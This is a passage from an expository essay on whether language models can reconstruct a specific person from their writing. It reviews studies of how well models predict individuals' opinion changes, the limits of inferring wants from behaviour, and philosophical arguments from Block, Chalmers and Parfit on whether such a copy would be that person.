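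R is how much the cameras seem to threaten privacy, and U is how useless they seem, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights p and w are how much the person cares about privacy and uselessness, respectively. At first R and U are both 1. Ruth has p = 4 and w = 0, and Daniel has p = 0 and w = 4, so both arrive at 7 − 4 = 3.

The council then announces that it will delete all footage after two days, which lowers R to ¼ and leaves U alone:

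Ruth: 7 − 4 × ¼ = 6

Daniel: 7 − 4 × 1 = 3

A program given only their ratings would have been exactly right about both people until the announcement. Afterwards, it would have no basis for treating them differently, and if it predicted 4.5 for both, it would be off by 1.5 points for each. If the two reasons were equally likely beforehand, a person's reaction to the news gives one bit of information about which reason they held, whereas their earlier rating of 3 gave none.

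Predicting a change is also stricter because a program can sometimes find a stated opinion in the record, or guess it from opinions that usually go with it. It can't look up a reaction to something that hadn't happened yet. It has to know which considerations hold the opinion in place. (It can still score well by predicting that nobody changes, if few people do, so a fair test has to check whether it picks out the ones who move.)

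The test also applies to Ruth's own explanation. If she still says 3 after the announcement and starts complaining about the cost, privacy may not have been her main reason, even if she believed it was. Or she may not trust the council to delete anything. Another fact, such as an independent audit confirming the deletions, could help distinguish these possibilities.

### What 54 people said about cameras, housing and health care

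Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind in *HugAgent*. They recruited more than 120 people and kept the 54 who passed their quality checks. The participants filled in a questionnaire about their opinions on surveillance cameras, health care and zoning (the rules about what people may build where), how important they considered various reasons, and how particular changes would affect their views. A chatbot then interviewed them aloud, with 8 to 20 questions and answers. As it went, it mapped which considerations seemed to cause which opinions, and used the map to choose follow-up questions.

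In one example about cameras, the participant says that people will oppose a system they can't trust, that safety is the priority, and that all groups should get the same treatment. After reading these answers, a model must infer a current belief, such as whether more accurate technology would make this person favor cameras more or less. It must also predict how the person's views would change if the authorities kept footage for only two days and looked at it only after something went wrong. For this, it predicts how the person would rate cameras from 1 to 10 and how much privacy, freedom and other reasons would matter to them from 1 to 5.

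There were 356 questions of the first kind and 1,386 of the second. For changed beliefs, an answer counted as correct if it was within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale. Li's group retested 18 participants after two weeks to see how consistent people were, and used the results of 13.

| Who answered | Current beliefs correct | Changed beliefs correct | Average error on changes (five-point scale) |
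|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 67.6% | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% | 1.29 |
| A model with the full interview and a search of it | 77.6% | 60.0% | 1.39 |
| The most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% | 2.54 |
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% | 1.88 |

Models recovered people's current beliefs fairly well but predicted changes in them poorly. On current beliefs, the best model closed about 62% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. On changes, the best model closed 38%. People repeated the direction of their changes 89% of the time, while the models predicted that direction correctly 71% to 83% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

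Most of the models' errors about direction occurred because they predicted no change when a person's opinion did change. On health care, GPT-4o was right about whether an opinion had changed only 49% of the time, but right about which way opinions moved 89% of the time.

GPT-4o did better with a person's interview on the same topic, getting 75% of current beliefs and 63% of changes right, compared with 58% and 40% when it had only demographic facts. Somebody else's interview didn't help it predict changes, and the same person's interview on a different topic barely helped, giving 59% for current beliefs and 45% for changes.

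Li and colleagues conclude that models match a question to related remarks in the interview and don't learn a way of reasoning that applies to new subjects. This is plausible, but people's views on housing may have little to do with their views on cameras. A close friend who knew only someone's views on one subject might not predict their views on the other much better than the models do.

Longer interviews made almost no difference to predicting changes. Giving a model the full interview instead of five answers raised its accuracy on current beliefs by about 5 percentage points, which could be chance, and changed its accuracy on changes by no more than 1 point. Removing or moving the most informative answers reduced accuracy more than replacing later answers with irrelevant text. A person's decisive reason may take up only two sentences, and a model can overlook it among the other answers.

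The study has limits as evidence about reasoning. People said how they would feel if a policy were different, but they didn't actually change their minds, and the Updike readers were wrong about this kind of hypothetical effect. Someone who agrees to cameras with a two-day limit also hasn't quite changed their opinion about cameras without one. Li's group describe the interviews as thinking aloud, but the chatbot asked people to explain the main cause of their support. Ericsson and Simon treat such explanations as different from thinking aloud and less reliable.

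### Reading strangers' arguments

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain about universal basic income, weight-loss drugs, and deciding football matches by penalty shootouts. On each topic, participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, read three comments from a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's views, and rated their agreement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

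Six models then predicted each person's final rating and ranking from the same comments and the person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic facts and personality scores. Five of the models showed no clear overall lean toward one side, but their average errors ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.82 for GPT-5 Mini. Llama, the sixth, had an average error of 0.90. These errors are hard to judge on their own because many people didn't change their opinions at all, and always predicting no change would have been exactly right for them.

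The group also reran three of the models after removing the demographic facts, the personality scores or both. The table shows the gap between the average human rating and the average prediction, in points on the five-point scale.

| What the model knew besides starting opinion and familiarity | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and personality | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
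| Personality only | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| Demographics only | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Neither | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Removing the demographic and personality information made no consistent difference. This measure is weak evidence about individuals, because a prediction that is too high for one person cancels out one that is too low for another. But the human data support the same conclusion. Apart from one category of employment, no demographic fact or personality trait was strongly related to how people's opinions changed, so this information gave the models little help.

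Starting opinions mattered far more. When the models had to guess these from the other facts, all six produced too few strong opinions, and their predictions of the final ratings were then clearly wrong too. A simulation that runs for many rounds could have this problem even if it begins with real opinions, because each round starts from the previous round's errors. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift.

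The rankings of the comments come closest to testing reasons. Pohl's group compared each person's ranking with the model's using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no relationship. The averages ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, so the models essentially could not predict which arguments a given person would find convincing. How persuasive people found a comment depended heavily on the reader, but each model tended to favor the same comments whoever it was simulating.

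In this study the models predicted changes of opinion too often, though usually of only one point, whereas in HugAgent they predicted them too rarely. Pohl's group suggests that a model may tend to predict a change whenever the prompt mentions that one is possible, but they didn't test this. The difference could also come from the questions, since one study described a new policy and the other supplied arguments. In both studies, the models were poor at predicting whose opinions would change.

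### Changes that people forget

Old letters have one advantage over interviews, because people forget that they changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman, who asked high school students for their views on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed the subject in small groups. In each group, a student secretly working for the researchers argued against everyone else. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. When asked for their original views, they remembered, on average, having opposed it, even though they knew that the researchers would check their memories against their earlier answers. Nobody reported that the discussion had changed their view.

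An interviewer who asked these students how their opinions had developed would have heard a false history. Dated letters avoid this problem. If the schoolteacher defended caning in a letter in 1861 and condemned it in another in 1874, the letters show the change even if she remembered in old age that she had always hated it. Researchers could give a model everything she wrote before 1874, along with the books and events that reached her that year, and see whether it predicted the change. They would still have to work out which of these changed her mind, and she may never have known that herself.

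## Would more text or a more capable model close the gap?

If a model reads all four hundred letters and still gets the schoolteacher's view of votes for women wrong, the letters may contain no evidence of her view, the model may have missed the evidence, or the evidence may fit several views, such as a complaint about politicians that either side could have made. A better model alone helps only if the letters settle the question and the old model missed the answer. Otherwise, somebody has to find out more about her.

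The same division appears in a model's average surprise at a person's answer A after reading their text X:

average surprise = H(A | X) + penalty

A better model lowers the penalty for wrong probabilities. More text can lower H(A | X), the uncertainty that even a perfect reader would still have, but only if the text is relevant to the answer. Experiments measure the sum of the penalty and this uncertainty, so a poor score doesn't show how much comes from each.

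### What never reaches the page

Philosophybear uses "Keats's correlation" to name the hope that what matters most about a person also shows most clearly in their writing. If it holds, what writing misses is mostly trivial. One objection is that someone might brood on something all their life and never express it. Philosophybear finds this implausible, because the brooding would show in what they do.

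That may be true of behavior in general but not of writing. Suppose the schoolteacher lost her faith at thirty and hid her doubts to keep her job. Her sister might have noticed how she behaved during prayers, but the schoolteacher had good reason to keep her doubts out of her letters. People hide some things because they matter, and the more these things matter, the less they could show in writing. In philosophybear's study of Victorian authors, writing best predicted the traits you would most expect to show in writing. This is encouraging for those traits, but it is weak evidence about central traits that rarely show in prose.

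Philosophybear guesses that a reconstruction based on a large body of writing, the person's genome and the best technology possible could be accurate in most respects except memory. It is still an open question whether specific memories leave detectable traces.

### One umbrella, two minds

Suppose the schoolteacher writes that she took her umbrella to chapel. Carrying it is a nuisance, with a cost of 1. Leaving it at home has an expected cost equal to the chance of rain times how much she minds getting wet. She may think rain is 20% likely and mind at 10, or think it 80% likely and mind at 2.5:

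0.2 × 10 = 2

0.8 × 2.5 = 2

Both are more than 1, so she takes the umbrella either way. She could be optimistic about the weather and hate getting wet, or be pessimistic about it and not much mind getting wet. Fifty more letters about umbrellas and similar skies wouldn't show which.

More text can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but only if it covers an occasion on which the two women would act differently. Suppose a letter describes what she did when she was caught in pouring rain without her umbrella and a cab home cost 5 on the same scale. Her chance of getting wet on foot was 100%, whatever she usually thought about the weather. The woman who minds getting wet at 10 would take the cab, and the woman who minds it at 2.5 would walk.

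### Wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no further behavior can resolve. They represent a person's wants as a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns those wants into behavior, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The resulting policy π is what the person would do in every situation:

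π = p(R)

They then imagine an observer who knows π perfectly. Even this observer can't work out R, because for any set of wants there is some planner that turns them into the same behavior. The simplest such planner ignores the wants and just does what the person does.

Scientists usually deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help. For the schoolteacher, some very short explanations are absurd:

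- She wants nothing, and just acts as she does.
- All she wants is to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she always succeeds.
- All she wants is to avoid doing what she does, and she always picks the worst option by her own standards.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behavior and a few extra instructions. Every correct explanation has to generate the same behavior, so none can be much shorter. A sensible explanation can also be reversed. If she dislikes getting wet and usually chooses well, you could equally say that she loves getting wet and usually chooses badly. The two reversals cancel, so both explanations predict the same behavior, and their programs are about the same length.

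Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

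Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently have such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being foolish. But the assumptions vary. The two cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently. If the schoolteacher gave the chapel more than she could afford, her minister might have called it devotion, while a modern reader might call it giving in to pressure.

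One objection is that this argument would also rule out physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and they could always write the whole history of the universe into the starting conditions and let the laws do nothing. Yet nobody gives up on simplicity in physics for that reason. The two cases differ because a physicist who draws the line between laws and starting conditions in the wrong place will eventually predict some experiment wrongly, while the competing accounts of the schoolteacher agree about everything she would ever do.

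A stronger reply is that the shortest program for her behavior might generate that behavior from her real wants and ways of thinking. The absurd explanations would then have to contain that program plus a few extra instructions, so strictly preferring the simplest explanation would rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann haven't excluded this. But the difference might be only a few characters of code, and a program that minimizes something is about as short as one that maximizes it. It would be odd if so small a difference were our only reason to think she disliked rain.

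One could also believe what she says she wants, which is sensible but requires the normative assumption that she is honest and knows herself. Knowledge of brains and evolution also helps, because a creature that always acted against its own wishes would be hard to explain. This evidence goes beyond her behavior, which is all the theorem covers.

The theorem assumes perfect prediction, so it doesn't rule out a model that answers as the schoolteacher would. It casts doubt on any attempt to say why she answered that way, or which of her choices were mistakes. But language models start with some assumptions, because they are trained on many novels, letters and quarrels in which people explain each other's behavior. A model is therefore unlikely to conclude that she loved getting wet. Cases like the gift to the chapel are harder, because human readers disagree about them too.

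### Made-up words and real mistakes

Yudkowsky uses a nonsense-word example to explore how far a better model could go. You have to make up some words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything you ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a 20% probability. Its surprise would be log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A mind that considered 10,000 nonsense words equally likely would have a surprise of 13.3 bits, so the first mind would have gained 11 bits of information about your choice from knowing you.

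Kulveit replied that people make both systematic and random errors. The easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to imitate the process that causes it. Predicting a random error is more like predicting lottery numbers, and a mind with limited resources would waste them by trying. Real behavior usually mixes the two. "Morvelkainen" sounds Finnish, so someone who knew you had just come back from Helsinki might have guessed the ending, but probably not the whole word.

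The schoolteacher's spelling shows the difference. If she always writes "recieve", a model can learn this from a few letters and predict it perfectly. Suppose she also makes a slip of the pen in one word out of 200, at random. More letters would help a model estimate that rate, but even a perfect estimate leaves an uncertainty of

−(1/200) log₂(1/200) − (199/200) log₂(199/200) ≈ 0.045 bits per word

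about where the next slip will be. No amount of text or computing can lower this if the slips really are random.

In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern leaves such randomness out of a reconstruction because of an old puzzle about free will. If a choice has no cause, it doesn't follow from your preferences and wishes, so it is hard to see what makes it yours.

But the rate of slips could be characteristic of the schoolteacher even if no single slip is. A good reconstruction of a changeable woman would change its mind about as often as she did, though not on the same days. Gwern's argument also doesn't apply to everything that text can't predict. If she refused an invitation because of a quarrel she never wrote about, a model might treat the refusal as noise even though she had a reason for it.

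### More text from the same person

The best recent evidence on amounts of personal data comes from surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built digital twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey. They gave three open models between 38 and 766 of each person's answers and tested them on 183 other questions. For Qwen 3, when it saw the raw answers and reasoned before replying, the results were:

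| Answers the model could see | Accuracy | Individual-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 38 (basic demographic facts) | 71.7% | 0.30 |
| 220 | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| 402 | 73.5% | 0.47 |
| 584 | 75.3% | 0.57 |
| 766 | 76.7% | 0.59 |

The correlation nearly doubled, so more data helped. But averaged over all the models and prompts, the last 182 answers raised it by only 0.006. The group had started with the questions that divided people most, but adding questions in random order gave much the same curve, so the order doesn't seem to explain why the last ones added so little.

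Part of this plateau must come from the models. In one setup, the last batch of answers lowered the correlation for Gemma 4, a Google model, from 0.54 to 0.50. Extra answers can't reduce what it is possible to know, because a perfect reader could ignore any that were useless. Given the full set of raw answers, Qwen's correlation was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.59 with it, so the records held information that the model didn't use when it answered directly.

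These results provide little evidence about beliefs, though, because only about seven of the 183 test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Many more were about work, housing, income and migration, which the records also covered.

Ordinary writing has given weaker results. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three small models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The posts did not reliably improve each model's predictions, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the error. On openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale with posts and 0.58 without. Even with posts, its error was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of people, compared with 0.2 for the most open quarter.

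Di Cursi's group also gave the models each person's true trait scores instead of posts. GPT-4 could turn these into suitable answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So for those two traits, at least, the difficulty was in inferring the scores from the posts. Either the posts contained too little information or GPT-4 interpreted them poorly. Both are plausible, because the posts averaged only about 870 words per person and GPT-4 is an old model.

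Other studies differ on when extra history stops helping. In *PersonaFactor* (2026), a small model answering personal questions improved rapidly with the first few items of a user's history and little after that. In *CoPA* (2026), another test of personalized answers, the full history gave the largest gains. *BehaviorBench* (2026) predicted people's trades from their past trades. A modest history gave much of the benefit on some tasks, but one method kept improving as the history grew. These differences are what you would expect if the plateau depends on the question and the method. The eight-year plateau in one volunteer's messages may depend on them too.

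Better methods can also get more from the same text. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) used a person's history to predict which arguments would persuade them. Selecting and summarizing relevant records worked much better than giving the model the raw history, and adding more raw records sometimes made predictions worse. After finishing the Reddit experiments, philosophybear found that changing one statistical step would have raised most of the AUC scores without any new comments. The average gain was 0.025, about a tenth of the typical distance to a perfect score.

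### Larger models

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, studied how prediction improves with the computing power used in training. One task was to predict people's answers in the 2019 round of an American survey from their answers in earlier rounds, going back to 1986. The best model they tested, with 34 billion parameters, got 65% right. They estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power, and that the trend points to a limit of 77%.

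The 77% is probably not a real ceiling. It seems to come from extending a straight line. Ziems and colleagues found that accuracy rises by 5 points for every 0.36 that a model's loss, or average surprise, falls. The best model's loss was 0.9, so a loss of zero would give

65 + 5 × (0.9 / 0.36) = 77.5%

But a model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 1 and always be right, so the line must bend before the loss reaches zero.

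The slow improvement is more credible. By the same kind of extrapolation, about 83 times the computing power would nearly eliminate the error in predicting how opinions divide within groups of people in Myanmar, one of the populations the models did worst on. Predictions of one person's later answers improve more slowly, probably in part because the earlier answers can't reflect a divorce or an illness that came afterwards. The forecast is based on much smaller training runs than those used for today's leading models, so it could be far off.

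Scale also didn't help with some choices in psychological experiments, including choices about risk, where the same person can behave differently from one session to the next. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on human choices from the five experiments where scaling looked weakest. Larger models did reliably better on only one.

A more capable assistant can be a worse model of people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 26 million choices by 208,000 participants in experiments. Newer base models, which are trained only to predict text, predicted the choices better than older ones. The further training that turns base models into assistants made their predictions worse, and the decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a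 model to give correct answers overwrites what it had learned about human errors. Further training on human choices improved predictions, even for experiments the model hadn't seen.

Binz's group also gave models each participant's age, sex, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This changed the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. The models presumably already had the participant's earlier choices from the same session, which may have made these facts redundant. Still, larger models did not benefit much more from them than smaller ones did.

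### Records other than writing

If the information isn't in the text, it may be somewhere else. Gwern compares the cost and size of several kinds of record:

| Record | Cost | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and personality tests | up to about $100 | 1–100 bits |
| Genome | under $1,000 | under 1 gigabyte |
| Emails, chats and other writing | nothing extra | under 10 gigabytes |
| Diary, ten minutes a day for 60 years | about 4,000 hours | under 2 megabytes |
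| Autobiography | not estimated | under 1 megabyte |
| Preserved brain | over $80,000 | terabytes |

The amount of data is a poor guide to how much it reveals about a person. A genome can suggest that the schoolteacher was prone to worry, but not what she worried about. It also shows tendencies that a life story would miss because they never had a chance to appear, such as a vulnerability to an illness she didn't get.

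For a living person, an interview is probably the most useful source for the effort it takes. The interviewer can ask about subjects the person never writes about, and can follow an ambiguous answer with a question like the one about the cab. The interview doesn't need to be long, since the Stanford twins kept most of their advantage with a fifth of the transcript. A diary has more room for doubts and private reasons, but its writer still chooses the subjects. Gwern doubts that more elaborate efforts, such as revisiting childhood places to bring back memories, are worthwhile.

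Accounts by other people can correct for what a writer consistently hides. Take the earlier model in which nine letters left half of what was distinctive about a writer's attitude unexplained. Now suppose the writer also slants every letter the same way, perhaps to seem respectable, and that this slant varies between people with a variance of ½. If the attitude has a variance of 1, as before, the unexplained share after n letters is

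v / (1 + v), where v = ½ + 9/n

Nine letters now leave 60% unexplained, and even an unlimited number would leave a third, because averaging doesn't remove the slant. Suppose the writer's sister also gives her opinion, with an independent error of variance 1. Together with the nine letters, it leaves

1 / (1 + 1/1.5 + 1) = 37.5%

It would take 90 letters to do as well without the sister's opinion. Her opinion would help less if she had formed it by reading the same letters, or if she had the same reasons to protect the family's reputation.

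Philosophybear would add the historical setting to the evidence, because it lets us make good guesses about what someone like Keats saw and remembered. Philosophybear estimates that all the surviving evidence about Keats may come to tens of millions of relevant bits. But many of those bits are redundant, and we can learn more from the setting about his generation than about him.

A brain is the only one of these records that might contain something the person never expressed to anyone. Present scans are far too coarse to record every synapse in a human brain, and nobody knows how to read a political opinion from a map of synapses. Gwern raises the possibility of using diaries to fill gaps in a badly preserved brain. A detailed scan could also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it would show how the person reached a decision as well as what they did. Someone would still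 have to decide which parts of that process count as wants and which as mistakes.

### How to recognize a real ceiling

If a model recovers a fact from someone's writing that it couldn't have found elsewhere or guessed from base rates, the writing must have contained evidence of that fact. But one model's failure doesn't show that the evidence is missing, since a later model may succeed. Evidence of a limit on what models can recover from text therefore has to come from a pattern of failures.

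Researchers could look for a limit to what text reveals about a person by giving models more and more of volunteers' old emails and diaries. They would try small and large models, with and without fine-tuning, and several ways of selecting and summarizing the text. If all of these setups levelled off at the same score, that would suggest the text held no more usable information. The researchers could then add a short interview. If the scores rose sharply, the models could already use such information, but the archives hadn't supplied it.

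For example, suppose volunteers repeat 80% of their answers when asked the same questions again, and always guessing the most common answer is right 59% of the time. Every method levels off at 66% with the archives, and the best reaches 75% when it also has the interviews. The extra nine points would be a fair estimate of how much the interviews added to the archives. If a new method later reached 72% from the archives alone, that would show that 66% was not the highest accuracy possible with them.

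Researchers could also test whether a person's writing is ambiguous about a trait or contains no evidence of it, by giving the model one fact and seeing whether its other guesses change. For example, they could tell it that the schoolteacher usually expected rain. If her letters mention the umbrella, a good model should then assign a lower probability to her having hated getting wet, because expecting rain would already explain the umbrella. If her letters never mention the weather, that probability should barely change.

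Researchers could also test models on invented writers. A program would give each writer beliefs and wants, then use known rules to generate letters based on them. In simple cases, the researchers could calculate exactly how well a perfect reader would infer those beliefs and wants from the letters. Any shortfall from that score would be due to the model, though real people would be harder to read.

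## Would a model that matched a person be that person?

Suppose a later model of the schoolteacher passed every test researchers could think of. It gave her answers for her reasons, and even her sister couldn't find a mistake. People could still disagree about whether the model had a mind, whether it was the schoolteacher, and whether it had moral claims on anyone. These questions can have different answers. For example, a baby cloned from the schoolteacher's cells would have a mind and moral claims, but it wouldn't be her.

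### The same words from different machinery

Matching someone's answers doesn't prove that a machine thinks, because very different processes can produce the same words. Ned Block argued this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), against philosophers who defined intelligence by behavior. On the best version of their view, intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. Block described a machine that could do this but, in his opinion, "has the intelligence of a toaster".

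Programmers first list every typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they imitate a definite person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When you type again, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun beforehand. With a good enough theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology, the programmers could even list exactly what she would say.

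One objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. With 100 sentences in an hour, the number of conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence fails if such a machine is possible even in principle. Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that a system avoid this explosion. Block answered that the amendment concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system.

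*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine, which answers with recorded replies, lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior and not its inner processes. Block himself acknowledges that recorded replies can't deal with this morning's news, but he thinks this doesn't matter, because an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either.

Block's argument shows that good answers aren't conclusive evidence of thought, but it gives little reason to doubt language models. No computer could store his list, so a model that converses sensibly for an hour must be working out most of its replies. Block also doesn't require machines to think as people do, since he would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

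Another of his examples is closer to a sideload. A robot's computer contains a description of your psychology. When someone asks who your favorite philosopher is, you think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". The computer uses its description of you to deduce that you would make that sound, and the robot makes it. Block doubts that the robot has had your thought. To show why, he replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and follows a manual about you. This person could produce the right sound without understanding the question. A language model that reads a file about Turchin and works out his reply is in a somewhat similar position.

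The philosopher William Lycan had objected to examples like this. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem just as absurd that they added up to an experience. Block admits that such intuitions are easy to manipulate and that his case against the robot is incomplete. Still, the example raises the possibility that a sideload runs on something with a mind of its own, different from the one it portrays, just as an actor playing Hamlet has the actor's thoughts and not Hamlet's.

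Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that some copies of a person would be conscious, but they would have to match more than the person's answers. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. You would talk and act as before. Chalmers finds it very unlikely that replacing one neuron would switch off your consciousness. If your consciousness faded slowly instead, you might lose all color from your experience while insisting that nothing had changed, which he also finds implausible. He concludes that you would probably stay conscious throughout, and that consciousness depends on how a system is organized, not what it is made of.

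Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological reject this conclusion. The argument for it relies on copying the brain's organization part by part, so even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't cover a model that matches the schoolteacher's answers in some other way.

### Einstein from the archive

Chalmers also considers rebuilding people from records, such as brain scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and other people's memories of them. He thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to do much of this with limited records, because the result would have to be organized like a human mind, which rules out many possibilities. If the AI reproduced the organization of Einstein's brain, an optimist would say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that he was still dead and this was a copy of him.

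A perfect match would not show whether the model was that person or a copy. Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons* that two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. If you paint one red, it no longer looks the same, but it is still the same ball. People who hope to survive usually want to remain the same person in the way the painted ball remains the same ball.

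To explore what makes someone the same person over time, Parfit imagines a traveler who presses a button on Earth. A scanner records the state of every cell in the traveler's body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and has the cut from that morning's shave. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers whether such a traveler survives. The table shows how many accepted or leaned toward each answer, grouped by what they thought makes someone the same person. A "further fact" is something beyond physical and psychological continuity, such as a soul.

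| View of personal identity | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| A further fact | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | 38% | 31% |

In a second version of Parfit's story, the scanner leaves the traveler alive but damages his heart, and he has a few days to live. He talks by video to his replica on Mars, who promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. The two are clearly different people, since the replica feels nothing when the traveler pinches himself. But Parfit argues that the traveler should regard having a replica as about as good as ordinary survival. On this view, it matters that someone will continue your memories, intentions, beliefs and character, whether or not that person is strictly you.

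### The right kind of cause

Philosophers disagree about what has to cause the later person's resemblance to the earlier one. Parfit distinguishes versions of the psychological view that require the normal cause, a working brain, from versions that accept any reliable cause or any cause at all. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, summarizes Parfit as holding that what matters is psychological connection and continuity with any cause. Parfit compares a replica to an artificial eye that gives a blind person accurate views of the room. You could insist that this isn't really seeing, but it would be just as good.

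Philosophybear is permissive too, arguing that you survive in the sense that matters ethically if someone in the future makes a person who is a certain way because you were that way, and the information has carried over. Peter Unger, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* cites, is stricter. He denies that you could move into another body even if someone copied the entire mental contents of your brain into that body's brain, which is far more than a model made from letters would carry over.

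The "because" requirement is also harder to meet with letters than with a scanner. If the schoolteacher wrote about her brother's accident on the ice, her experience caused the letter, and the letter caused the model's apparent memory. But the model has to fill in details the letter leaves out, such as the sound of the ice, from general knowledge. Those details may be right, but her experience that day didn't cause them.

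Parfit describes a climber whose companion shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked unconscious. The companion later tells him what the shout was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from the companion's report, so Parfit says it isn't a real memory in the ordinary sense of the word. The model's detail about the ice has an even weaker claim to be a memory, because the companion was at least there.

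The more a reconstruction relies on what people have in common, the less of it comes from the person, even if every detail is correct. Accepting any kind of cause doesn't fully solve this, because a lucky guess about someone isn't caused by that person at all. The same hymns and the same kind of village may have shaped both the schoolteacher and the texts the model learned from, but that connection would be just as strong if she had never lived.

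### Ten copies of Keats

Copies are a problem for the psychological view. Chalmers imagines that a computer runs an upload of him, DigiDave, while his original body, BioDave, is still alive. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. And if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

People could run the schoolteacher's file on any number of computers. Two copies could disagree about Mr. Hale's speech. They would then be two people, so they couldn't both be the one woman who died in 1890.

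One reply is that a copy is the schoolteacher only if it has no equal rival. Whether the copy in Leeds is her would then depend on whether somebody in Osaka has started another, even if neither copy ever hears of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar oddity with brains. If you can survive with half a brain, then on this view you survive when surgeons transplant one half and destroy the other, but you die if they transplant the two halves into different heads.

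Philosophybear prefers to say that ten copies of Keats would be ten people who share an early part of their lives, much as conjoined twins share part of a body. All ten would have survived from the nineteenth century. David Lewis had defended a similar view about brains that divide, which the encyclopedia compares to two roads that run together before they fork. The view has the strange result that ten people would have been present when one man wrote "Ode to a Nightingale", because he was copied centuries later.

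Parfit asked how one of these people is related to the later life of another. Before the fork they share everything, so the first Keats is already continuous with what the second will become, although they are different people. So even on Lewis's view, a person can be continuous with someone's later life without being that person. Parfit would say that we should care about the continuity and stop asking which copy is really Keats.

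A copy couldn't settle whether it is the original person by reporting how it feels. If a machine duplicated you while you were briefly unconscious, two people would wake up in identical boxes. Both would remember your life and believe they were the original, but one of them would be wrong. Likewise, if the schoolteacher's model sincerely said that it was her, that would be evidence only that someone had built it well.

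### If people are animals

On another view, called animalism, you are a living human organism, and you last as long as it does. The schoolteacher's organism died in 1890, so no model could be her, however exact. Parfit mentions Christians who believe something similar and insist on burial because they think that if their ashes were scattered, even God could create only a replica.

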